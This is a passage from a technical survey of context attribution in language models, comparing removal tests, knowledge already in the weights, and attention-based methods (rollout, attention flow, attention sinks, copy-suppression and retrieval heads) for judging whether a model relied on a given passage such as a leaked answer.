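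Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, treat repetition the opposite way. Their score, RISE, counts only the information about the output that a passage provides beyond the rest of the context. Their motivating example is someone who gets the same directions to a café from two people, and they argue that the first person should get most of the credit. But their formula gives two exact duplicates a score of zero each, so an investigator who relied on it would conclude that the model used neither copy of a leaked answer.

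Real documents often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long illustrated documents such as financial reports. In 19.5 percent of the questions in their main sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the place listed in the benchmark. When they masked only the listed place in such documents, 76 to 94 percent of correct answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they masked every copy they had found, 20 to 53 percent did. These figures come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, and some of the answers that stayed correct may have come from copies they missed or from knowledge in the weights. Masking the copies found by an automatic search produced most of the additional drop, so an investigator need not find every copy by hand.

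Masking every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on that fact. But if two regions both state it, masking either one or both can't show which the model read, as Yuan and colleagues point out.

### What to put in the passage's place

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by how they remove an input, which model behaviour they measure and how they summarise its influence. The removal method matters because every option changes something besides the passage's content.

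Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of its neighbours. Cohen-Wang and colleagues imagine a context in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

Deletion can also push a model towards a particular answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from a standard test in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave the same answer to 87 percent of the items, up from 52 percent. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept only 22 percent of its above-chance performance. Correcting for its preference for one answer raised this to 49 percent, so the preference accounted for about a third of the apparent loss. Deleting a sentence damages a text less than deleting every noun,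 but a similar bias could mislead an investigator. If a model tends to choose B whenever text is missing, deleting a note that says B will seem to have no effect, even if the model had relied on the note.

Masking replaces the passage with a placeholder, which keeps the rest of the prompt in position. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends a dedicated mask token, arguing that it avoids giving the model unnatural input. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) disagree in *ICE*, reporting that masking produces degenerate outputs in models that write from left to right. Liaw and colleagues instead leave the text in place and reduce the attention it receives, though they note that researchers haven't agreed on how to do this.

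Replacing a passage with a neutral one of the same length preserves the prompt's length and, if the replacement is well written, its fluency. *LIME-LLM* (2026) generates fluent replacements because random deletion tests models on broken text. But replacement text has its own content, and the choice between deletion and replacement can reverse a result. Basu and Chakraborty kept the 20 percent of words that an explanation rated most important, deleted or replaced the rest, and checked whether the kept words preserved the model's prediction better than a random selection of the same size. For Llama-3.2 on one task, the kept words did better 86.4 percent of the time when the other words were deleted, but only 42.6 percent when they were replaced with words from other examples. The difference between deletion and replacement was usually much smaller, but it changed the conclusion in 5 of 28 comparisons.

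Their random baseline also works for passages. An investigator can delete other passages of the same length and measure how far the probability falls. If it falls as far as it did when the note was deleted, the drop from deleting the note is weak evidence that the model relied on it.

Changing a passage to contradict the original tests whether the answer follows the passage's content. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took facts that appeared in both a model's answer and the documents it was given, usually dates, and changed them in the documents. They counted an answer as coming from the documents if the model gave the altered fact, and as coming from memory if it kept the original. In six models, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the answers came from memory by this test. Their first version left the document titles unchanged, so a page headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed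 the year. Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

Contradicting a passage introduces a conflict that wasn't in the original prompt. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the old date in 4.6 percent of cases, compared with 16.3 percent when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. The result therefore depends partly on how plausible the false date is. In about a quarter of cases, the larger Qwen2.5-14B gave both dates and disputed the source.

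A model that follows the false date may still have relied on memory the first time, when its memory and the documents agreed. Qwen2.5-7B could give 220 of its answers without any documents, yet in 191 of those cases it followed the edited version. It usually follows the documents when they contradict its memory, but the test doesn't show which of them produced the original answer.

### Knowledge in the weights

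Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, deliberately created an overlap between context and memory. They trained a copy each of LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity texts, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They could then apply the same attribution method to the same context in a model that had learned part of the material and in one that hadn't. When the models answered multiple-choice questions without any context, the training raised accuracy from 42.2 to 76.6 percent for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8 to 96.8 percent for Qwen3-8B.

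Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, contains 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, each with six segments of context. Three segments come from the training texts and three from a collection that the models never saw in training. GPT-4o selected the most relevant segments for each question, the researchers shuffled them, and GPT-4o then rewrote them as one continuous document.

Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, TracLLM, AttriBoT, which is a fast approximation of leave-one-out, and TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal states at the answer with those at each token of the context. They introduced four metrics:

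- The base-model context attribution score (BCS) uses the original model. It combines the share of the context's benefit to accuracy that the $k$ highest-scoring segments provide alone with the share that disappears when they are removed. The BCS is the geometric mean of the two.
- Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) measures how similarly a method ranks the segments in the original and the trained model, with most weight on the top ranks.
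- The attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC.
- Source separation precision (SSP) is the share of segments for which a method's scores correctly indicate whether the segment came from the training texts. Guessing gives 0.5.

With $k = 3$, the results for LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, in that order, were:

| Method | BCS | CAC | APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.56 / 0.49 / 0.38 | 0.42 / 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.48 / 0.43 / 0.45 |
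| TokenShapley | 0.13 / 0.53 / 0.45 | 0.43 / 0.42 / 0.46 | 0.20 / 0.47 / 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.43 / 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.36 / 0.34 / 0.47 | 0.39 / 0.38 / 0.45 |
| TracLLM | 0.53 / 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.36 / 0.34 / 0.37 | 0.43 / 0.45 / 0.47 |

The two parts of the BCS again show the effect of repetition. In Qwen3-32B, the segment that ContextCite ranked first provided 57 percent of the context's benefit on its own, but removing it reduced that benefit by only 7 percent, because the other segments could largely replace it.

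The rankings changed a lot after training. Two random orderings of six segments would have a CAC of about 0.3 on average, so the lowest values in the table are barely better than chance. Some of this instability may be noise from ranking segments with similar scores, and a control model trained on unrelated texts would help show how much. The scores also fell for the three methods that use the probability of the response, but TokenShapley's hardly changed.

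Trinh and colleagues treat the changed rankings as a fault because, they argue, a segment that contributes to an answer still contributes after the model has learned the same material. But if the scores measure dependence, they should fall, because the model now needs the segment less. The results are a problem for anyone who reads a low score as evidence that the model didn't use the segment.

No method could distinguish the two kinds of segment, and the best SSP was 0.52. This is less surprising given that the researchers calculated SSP only on questions that the trained model answered correctly with no context. The model needed none of the six segments to answer those questions, so removing a segment from the unseen collection might also have had little effect.

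The usual quality measures, including the linear datamodeling score (LDS), can't detect when a passage overlaps with what the model already knows. Deleting the passage leaves that knowledge in place, both when a method calculates its scores and when the LDS checks them. ContextCite had an LDS of 0.97 with LLaMA3-8B on a separate set of questions about Wikipedia articles, but that score doesn't show whether the model already knew the answers.

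Abbas and colleagues found a similar weakness in models they hadn't trained. They tested how well attribution scores separated answers that followed the edited documents from answers that came from memory, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tested it on. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the documents, at the exact position of the disputed date, scored higher, averaging 0.79. But for Qwen2.5-7B this fell from 0.78 to 0.65 on answers that the model could already give without documents. They conclude that the comparison measures what the model had already learned rather than what it used to answer.

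### A leaked answer that the model could have reached alone

In the earlier example with the option scores, the note added 4 to B's score, but deleting it lowered the probability of B only from 99.9 to 94.8 percent. In a model trained without any chemistry, the same note would also add 4 to B's score, but deleting it would lower the probability from 94.8 to 25 percent. Removing the same contribution to the score therefore lowers the probability by about 5 percentage points in one model and 70 in the other.

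This difference comes from the probability scale. Deleting the note lowers the log-odds of B by exactly 4 in both models. When the model's probabilities are available, it helps to check log-odds as well, because a small drop in probability from near certainty can hide a large contribution.

If the model works through the chemistry only when it hasn't been given the answer, removing the note may cause a change close to zero on any scale, including log-odds, even though the note produced the original answer. Similarly, removing one of the two repeated passages lowers the log-odds of B by only 0.19, but removing the other as well lowers them by a further 4.95. Networks can also compensate internally for a missing part, which researchers call self-repair.

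None of this matters to the examiner, who only needs to know whether the output depended on the passage. But it matters to the company that has forbidden the use of a rival's file. If removing the file doesn't change the model's recommendation, that is evidence of compliance only if the model had no other way to reach it. Running the model without the file shows whether it had another way, but not whether it used it when the file was present.

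A large drop is easier to interpret. If deleting other passages of the same length has little effect, and replacing the passage with neutral text gives the same result as deleting it, there is good evidence that this output depended on the passage. These tests don't show how the passage affected the answer, because the drop could be the same whether it acted directly, through relay tokens or through the written reasoning.

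## Reading attention weights directly, and the case against it

Attention weights come from the original run, whereas removal tests change the prompt and so show what a model does with a different input. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record the weights while it answers the chemistry question, then look up how much weight the final position gave to the note. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, call this the easiest and most popular way to interpret a model's decisions. But observing a large weight on the note does not by itself show that the model used the note, and researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how to justify that inference.

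### From one head to the whole network

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still study often, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so there are 144 attention weights from the final position to any one token of the note. With so many to choose from, an investigator can probably find one head that attends strongly to the note and another that gives it almost no weight.

One remedy is to average the heads in a layer, but this treats all heads as equally important when they aren't. If one head gives the note a weight of 0.9 and the other eleven give it nothing, the average is 0.075, even if that one head determines the answer. Researchers can use removal tests to learn how much each head should count. An average also covers only one step of attention, so it misses information that reaches the answer through a relay token.

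Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to follow such indirect routes. Let $W_l$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, with one row for each position that receives information. Because the residual stream carries each position's own vector forward, they mix the matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$, then multiply the results from layer to layer:

$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R_1 = A_1, \qquad R_l = A_l R_{l-1}$$

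The entry of $R_l$ in row $i$ and column $j$ estimates how much of input token $j$ has reached position $i$ after $l$ layers.

Take a network with two layers and three tokens, in the order hint, relay, answer. Suppose the layer-1 weights and their mixture with the identity are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

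In layer 2, the answer position gives the hint no weight at all. Its row is (0, 0.9, 0.1), which becomes (0, 0.45, 0.55) after mixing. Its rollout score for the hint is then

$$0 \times 1 + 0.45 \times 0.4 + 0.55 \times 0.05 = 0.18 + 0.0275 \approx 0.21$$

The relay gets a weight of 0.30 and the answer token itself gets 0.50, which brings the total to 1, apart from rounding. Someone who checked only the layer-2 weights would conclude that the answer did not depend on the hint.

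Attention flow, their other method, treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow between the hint and the answer. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The path through the relay has capacities 0.45 and 0.4, so it carries 0.4. The path that stays at the answer position in layer 2 and reaches the hint in layer 1 carries 0.05. Together they give a flow score of 0.45, more than twice the rollout score. Flow scores for different tokens don't add up to 1 (here they are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55), so they can't be read as shares.

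### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses only the weights and ignores the value vectors, which determine what actually moves.

Suppose the residual stream at each position holds two numbers, one recording "the text above marks B as correct" and the other recording everything else. The hint starts with a 1 in the first slot. In layer 1 the relay attends to the hint with weight 0.8 and so picks up 0.8 of that mark. If the layer-2 head copies the first slot into its value vectors, the relay passes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the mark to the answer position. If the head copies only the second slot, the relay passes on none of it. The attention weights can be the same in both cases, which would make the rollout score 0.21 in both. Of that score, 0.18 runs through the relay and 0.03 comes from the answer position's direct attention to the hint in layer 1. If the layer-1 value vectors also left out the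 first slot, the hint could have a rollout score of 0.21 even though the mark never left the hint's position.

The half-and-half mixture is also an assumption. It fits a layer whose attention heads add about as much to the residual stream as the stream already contains, but real layers can add much more or much less.

In a model that writes from left to right, rollout also favours early tokens. Abnar and Zuidema developed it on networks in which every position can attend to every other, and warn that masking later tokens biases both of their scores towards the start of the text. The bias grows with depth. With three tokens and heads that spread their weight evenly over the tokens they can see, the last position's rollout score after two layers is 0.32 for the first token and 0.24 for the second. After twelve layers, the depth of GPT-2 small, the first token's score is 0.94, even though every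 head still weights all visible tokens equally. This happens because the first token can attend only to itself, so any share rollout assigns to it stays there. A stray note above a question would therefore score somewhat higher just because it comes early. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can see before applying their methods to such models.

They tested the three scores on a small six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the word that matters is "key". They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word, ranked the words by the effect on the probability of the correct class, and compared that ranking with the one from each attention score. In the final layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for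 flow. Raw weights did well only in the first layer (0.69), where each position still mostly represents its own word. These are averages over 2,000 sentences, and the standard deviation for rollout was 0.24, so the ranking for any one sentence could be much worse. On a larger pretrained model that classifies sentence sentiment, none of the three scores had an average correlation above 0.14 with a measure based on gradients.

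*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared their scores only with measures computed from the same network, not with an independent record of which words were relevant. This is the less serious problem for finding out what a model relied on, because the words people judge relevant may not be the ones the network uses. The more serious problem is that rollout gives the note the same score whether the investigator is asking about B or C. The paper's alternative addresses this by computing a separate score for each possible output.

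### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument about attention weights started with older networks that had only one attention layer. A recurrent network processed the text word by word in both directions and produced a vector for each word. The attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a label, such as "negative review". Since there was one weight per word, many papers printed the text with the heavily weighted words highlighted and presented those words as the reason for the label.

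In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested that practice in three ways, on tasks ranging from film reviews to hospital discharge notes. They first checked whether the weights agreed with other measures of importance. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation with leave-one-out scores was between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the dataset and class. The average correlation with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, was between 0.08 and 0.47.

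They then shuffled the weights at random among the words, 100 times for each text, and measured how much the output changed. Often it hardly changed, even when one word had originally held most of the weight. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the real ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They found such weights for many texts. In one film review, the network had put its weight on "waste", which seems a good reason to call a review negative. Moving the weight to "was" left the prediction at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive.

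Patients with diabetes were an exception. For them, shuffling the weights did change the prediction, and very different weights with the same output were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those discharge notes reveal the diagnosis, so the prediction changes sharply when the network doesn't attend to them. A leaked answer could have the same effect when the model can't otherwise solve the question. If it can, other parts of the text would support the same answer and the weights would look replaceable.

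Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the important vectors among those the attention layer receives. They did not test the stronger claim that the weights identify important words. They set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the rest so that they still summed to 1, and reran only the final part of the network. Without the rescaling, the weighted average of the vectors would have shrunk to a size that did not occur in training.

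Removing the vector with the highest weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 percent of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label, even though these networks typically attended to ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith then removed vectors one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until the label changed. Ranking by gradient often required fewer removals than ranking by attention. In every network with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words before the attention layer), ranking by gradient required fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it required more.

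The results depended heavily on the encoder. Replacing the recurrent encoder with one that looked only at neighbouring words made labels flip after far fewer removals. With no encoder, even fewer were needed, and attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace found a similar pattern. When the encoder processed each word separately, the average correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Much of the trouble therefore came from the encoder mixing information between words. By the time the attention layer assigned a weight to "waste", the vector at that position contained information from a good part of the review.

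Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected that Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights detached the weights from the network that computes them. A trained network computes its weights from the text by a fixed rule. Choosing new weights separately for each text leaves so much freedom that finding some that give the same prediction is no surprise. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

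They proposed four tests. One sets all attention weights equal and retrains the model. On two news datasets this barely lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall (on one of them it was 0.960 instead of 0.964). They dropped those datasets, reasoning that attention can't explain a result that doesn't require it. On the diabetes dataset the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test retrains the same network from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

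In the third test they trained a simple network that sees each word separately, and imposed attention weights from elsewhere on it. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
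| Taken from an adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial network comes from the fourth test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a network to give the same predictions as the original while keeping its attention weights as different as possible, by minimising the difference in predictions minus $\lambda$ times the difference in weights. The network had to follow one rule for all texts. On all four datasets, such networks matched the original's accuracy with clearly different weights, but the weights could not move as far as in Jain and Wallace's search before the predictions got worse. As the last row shows, these weights were also mostly poor guides for the simple network.

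The table is good evidence that trained attention weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that the network relied on the words it weighted heavily. If weights from one network help another classify reviews, they pick out words that predict the label, but the first network could still have based its decision on something else. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a decision depends on what one wants from an explanation, and that the alternative weights should give pause to anyone looking for the one faithful account of how a network linked its input to its output.

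Much of this evidence reads differently once use is distinguished from dependence. The search for alternative weights tests dependence, meaning whether the output would have changed if the network had attended elsewhere. Like a removal test, it can miss use when information is repeated, as it would be if "waste" and "was" both carried the gist of the review. Repetition also explains why most documents keep their label after losing their top sentence. As Serrano and Smith point out, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to label it.

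Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, wanted to know why anyone was using attention for this at all. If the aim is to find the input words that mattered most for a prediction, saliency methods exist for exactly that purpose and follow the computation from the input to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle. A simple saliency score multiplies the gradient at a word by the word's input vector:

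$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \cdot x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for word $i$ and $f_c$ is the output for class $c$. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to changes in $x_i$, and the product estimates how much the word contributed to the output. Computing the product takes one extra pass through the network.

Their case is convincing within its limits, but saliency doesn't establish whether the model relied on a note either. Gradients can shrink towards zero when a network is confident, which they call saturation. In the earlier option-score example, B had a probability of 99.9 percent with the note in the prompt. At that point, a small increase in B's score raises its probability at a rate of only about 0.001 per unit, compared with 0.049 at 94.8 percent. A saliency score computed on the probability would make the note look irrelevant, though it supplied half of B's score.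 Computing saliency on B's score itself avoids this. Bastings and Filippova also concede that a list of single-word weights can't represent how the words combine, and they cite work by Kindermans and colleagues that found some saliency methods unreliable.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a later objection from Neely and colleagues to the correlation test that both sides had accepted. Comparing attention with gradients makes sense only if gradients come close to measuring how much each word matters to the model, and Neely and colleagues found that many methods for scoring words barely agree with one another. Pruthi and colleagues, whom Bastings and Filippova cite, trained networks to put little attention weight on words that the networks demonstrably relied on.

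### What carries over to transformers

Today's language models differ from those classifiers in ways that cut in both directions.

A recurrent encoder passes information between words without using attention, so the attention weights don't show that exchange. In a transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, so the weights from all layers together cover every route the note's content could have taken to the answer. If every route included a weight of zero, an investigator would know that the model hadn't used the note. In practice, softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero to a token that a position can see, and very small weights across many heads can add up.

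The finding that equal weights do almost as well shouldn't carry over to a model that has to pick one letter out of a marking sheet. Sorting news articles by topic needs little more than a count of the words, whereas picking out the letter is more like translation. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Vashishth and colleagues, who found that random weights barely affected text classifiers while equal weights badly damaged a translation system.

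The objection about mixing, however, is stronger for transformers. The classifiers mixed words once before attending, but a transformer mixes them again in every layer. By layer 20, a head that attends to option B's line is attending to a vector with contributions from the question, the note and much else. A low weight on the note's own tokens in late layers is therefore weak evidence that the note's content isn't reaching the head. A high weight is ambiguous too, because the vectors at those tokens also contain information from earlier text. Rollout is meant to undo this mixing, under the assumptions described above.

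The flip tests transfer poorly to language models because, as Serrano and Smith point out, these models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, and almost anything might change which one ranks first. This matters less for a multiple-choice letter than for a paragraph of reasoning.

### Large weights on tokens that contribute little

Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a correction for part of what the weights miss. A head adds the sum of $\alpha f(x)$ over all tokens to the residual stream, where $\alpha$ is the attention weight and $f(x)$ is the token's vector after the value and output matrices have transformed it. They measure the length of the product, $\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$, instead of $\alpha$ alone. Suppose a full stop has a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, while the letter B in the note has a weight of 0.1 and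 a transformed vector of length 2. The full stop looks six times as important by weight, but its product has a length of 0.06, compared with 0.2 for the letter.

This pattern is realistic, since Kobayashi and colleagues found that frequent tokens often get high weights but have short vectors, as *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) recounts. That paper builds the correction into the attention matrix by multiplying each column by the length of the corresponding vector, and one could run rollout on the corrected matrix. The correction would not have helped in the two-slot example, however, because length measures how much a token contributes, not what it contributes. The relay's value vector contained none of the hint, but it still held the relay's other content, so it was not short.

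The most extreme case is usually the first token of the text. In many language models, many heads put a large part of their weight on this token regardless of what it is, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. The older explanation is that heads put their weight on the sink when they have nothing to retrieve. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, this effectively switches the head off. A newer explanation is that sinks limit mixing between positions. If every head in every layer averaged over the whole text, the vectors at different positions would grow more and more alike, and putting most of the weight on a token with a value vector close to zero slows this down. The two explanations are compatible, and under both, a large weight on a sink indicates that the head is moving little information.

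Sinks distort any comparison of raw weights. If a head gives 0.90 to the first token and 0.02 to the note, the note has a fifth of the weight that isn't on the sink, even though 0.02 looks negligible. In another prompt, the same head might give the sink 0.50 and the note 0.05. The note's raw weight has then more than doubled, while its share of the remaining weight has halved. Rollout uses raw weights as measures of influence, so it assigns the sink a large influence on everything.

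### Heads that attend to a passage and suppress it

A large weight may go with a small contribution, as discussed above, but it may also go with a large contribution in the opposite direction. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) set up a conflict between a false statement in the prompt and what a model had learned in training. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the context or recall "Apple" from its weights. The study used 10,000 prompts of this form for each of two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

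GPT-2 ranked the false answer above the true one in 96 percent of cases. To find out how, Ortu and colleagues converted what each part of the network added to the residual stream into next-token scores, using the matrix that the model applies after its last layer. This shows how much each part raises or lowers the score of "Google" relative to "Apple", although the method can mislead in early layers. The gap between the two answers appeared after the fifth layer and came more from attention than from the feed-forward networks.

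A few heads had most of the effect on which answer scored higher. Several in layers 7, 9 and 10 strongly favoured the false answer, "Google". Two others, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, accounted for about 70 percent of the network's total effect against it. All of these heads attended mainly to the token "Google", even the two opposing heads, which might have been expected to attend to "iPhone" and retrieve "Apple" from there. The heads that favoured "Google" copied the token. The two opposing heads helped "Apple" mainly by lowering the score of "Google", and did little to raise the score of "Apple" itself.

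Ortu and colleagues then removed the two suppressing heads, which cut the share of true answers from 4.13 to 0.65 percent. When they instead multiplied those heads' attention weights from the last position to "Google" by five, changing two attention values out of 33,264, the share rose from 4 to 50 percent. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three values raised it from 30 to 50 percent.

The model repeated the false statement less often when its attention to the statement was higher. An investigator who read those weights as a measure of reliance would have got the direction of the effect wrong. In the chemistry case, a head with a weight of 0.8 on the letter B might have pushed the model towards answering B or away from it. Averaging over heads makes this worse, because it combines copying heads and suppressing heads as if they had the same effect. Neither rollout nor the length of the value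 vectors can distinguish the two kinds of head.

The intervention is somewhat artificial. It multiplies the chosen weights by five after softmax and leaves the others unchanged, so the weights no longer sum to 1. A weight of 0.5 becomes 2.5, which no real prompt could produce. Removing the two heads avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion, though the effect is small in absolute terms because the model gave few true answers to begin with.

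Two groups repeated the work in 2025. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found a flaw in the prompts. The original selection was supposed to include only facts the model could complete correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 small put the true answer first for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. Some of the 96 percent were therefore not contests. After filtering the prompts, they still found the same division between heads in both models. Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, showed much less specialisation, with one head contributing heavily to the false answer and many heads contributing to the true one. The tendency to copy also weakened when they turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), which suggests that much of the original effect came from completing a repeated sentence.

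Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found that strengthening the suppressing heads can also suppress a correct answer stated in the prompt, so the heads seem to work against copying in general rather than only against falsehoods. The effect varied with the subject of the prompt, more so in the larger model. This fits the earlier findings of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), who studied the same two heads in GPT-2 small in *Copy Suppression*. They found that the heads make a token less likely when it is already a likely prediction and also appears earlier in the text. They also found that removing the layer-10 head often makes the layer-11 head suppress such tokens more strongly, a case of self-repair.

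If a leaked answer is right, some heads may therefore attend to the note while lowering the score of the correct option. Their output depends on the note, so in a sense the model is using it, but against the answer the note gives. Whether the model as a whole relied on the note to answer B depends on the balance between these heads and the ones that copy, and the attention weights don't measure that balance.

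### Inferring hint use from attention shares

Some researchers still infer reliance from attention weights. In *H2R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) train models on three-part competition mathematics problems, using the solutions to the first two parts as hints for the third. To find out whether the models used the hints, Tu and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to each section of the prompt. With no hints, the problem statement received 0.65 and the final question 0.34. With the fullest hints, these shares fell to about 0.25 and 0.07, and the attention they lost went to the hint sections. Tu and colleagues conclude that the model shifts its reliance from the problem to the hints, and call the pattern mechanistic evidence that it integrates the hints into its reasoning.

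The first two shares already add up to 0.99. Since the total is fixed, any text added to the prompt takes its share from them, whether or not it is useful. If the hints were twice as long as everything else and the model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the original sections would fall to a third of the total, close to the 0.32 they ended up with. Tu and colleagues also tested a prompt that contained only the first hint, so the second could not receive any attention. They nevertheless take the fact that attention went to the first hint and not to the second as a sign that the model identifies the relevant content.

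One of their comparisons fits the interpretation poorly. Solutions written by experts improved accuracy more than solutions written by another model, even though they drew less attention to the first part of the problem and its solution (0.23 and 0.18, compared with 0.33 and 0.26).

They also plot the attention on individual tokens for one problem, averaged over all heads in the last eight layers and over everything the model wrote. They scale it so that the top token scores 1. When the hints were wrong and the model failed, the top token was in the text of the second part, which they read as a failure to use the hint. When the hints were right and the model succeeded, it was in the solution to the first part, which they read as successful use. But some token always scores 1 with this scaling. And if the top token in the failed run had been in the wrong solution, they could just as easily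 have said that the bad hint misled the model.

The same paper has better evidence that the hints mattered. Across eight models with no special training, adding the first part's solution raised accuracy on the third part by 2.8 to 13.8 percentage points, and adding the second part's solution raised it by 0.7 to 17.4. Comparing accuracy with and without the hints, which doesn't require attention weights, shows that some of the correct answers depended on them.

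Tu and colleagues could make the attention shares more informative by also measuring them on prompts with hints from unrelated problems, matched for length. This would show how much of the shift any added text produces. In a different experiment, they trained models with unrelated hints and found no consistent gain over training with no hints. A larger attention shift for the relevant hints would show that the model distinguishes them from irrelevant text. It would not show whether the heads responsible were copying from the hints, suppressing them or carrying nothing from them to the answer.

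## Attention scores checked against removal tests

Tu and colleagues averaged attention over all the heads in several layers, as if every head had the same function. A more careful approach uses only the heads whose attention weights correlate with the effect of removing text. Several groups have tried this since 2024, and their results are the best support for treating attention weights as evidence of reliance.

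### Heads that copy from the prompt

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for attention heads that copy text from the prompt into the answer. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park, in sunny weather, as the best activity San Francisco has to offer.

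By their definition, a head copies a token if the model is writing a token from the needle and the head's largest attention weight falls on that same token in the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, the head's retrieval score is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies 9 of the needle's 10 tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only 3 to 6 percent of heads exceeded that threshold, and between 45 and 73 percent scored zero. Chat training hardly changed which heads were retrieval heads.

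Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model below 50 percent on the needle test, while switching off random heads lowered scores much less. With some of the retrieval heads off, a model's answer included the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them off, the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

The weights were also informative in unaltered runs. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text, the usual attention sink. When it answered from the wrong part of the text, the heads were active but attended to that part.

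Switching off retrieval heads made little difference on standard test questions that the model answered directly, presumably because the answers came from knowledge in the weights. It made a large difference when the model reasoned in writing first, because the model then missed details in the question. So if switching off these heads changed the answer in the chemistry case, that would not by itself show that the model had relied on the note, because the model might instead have missed part of the question.

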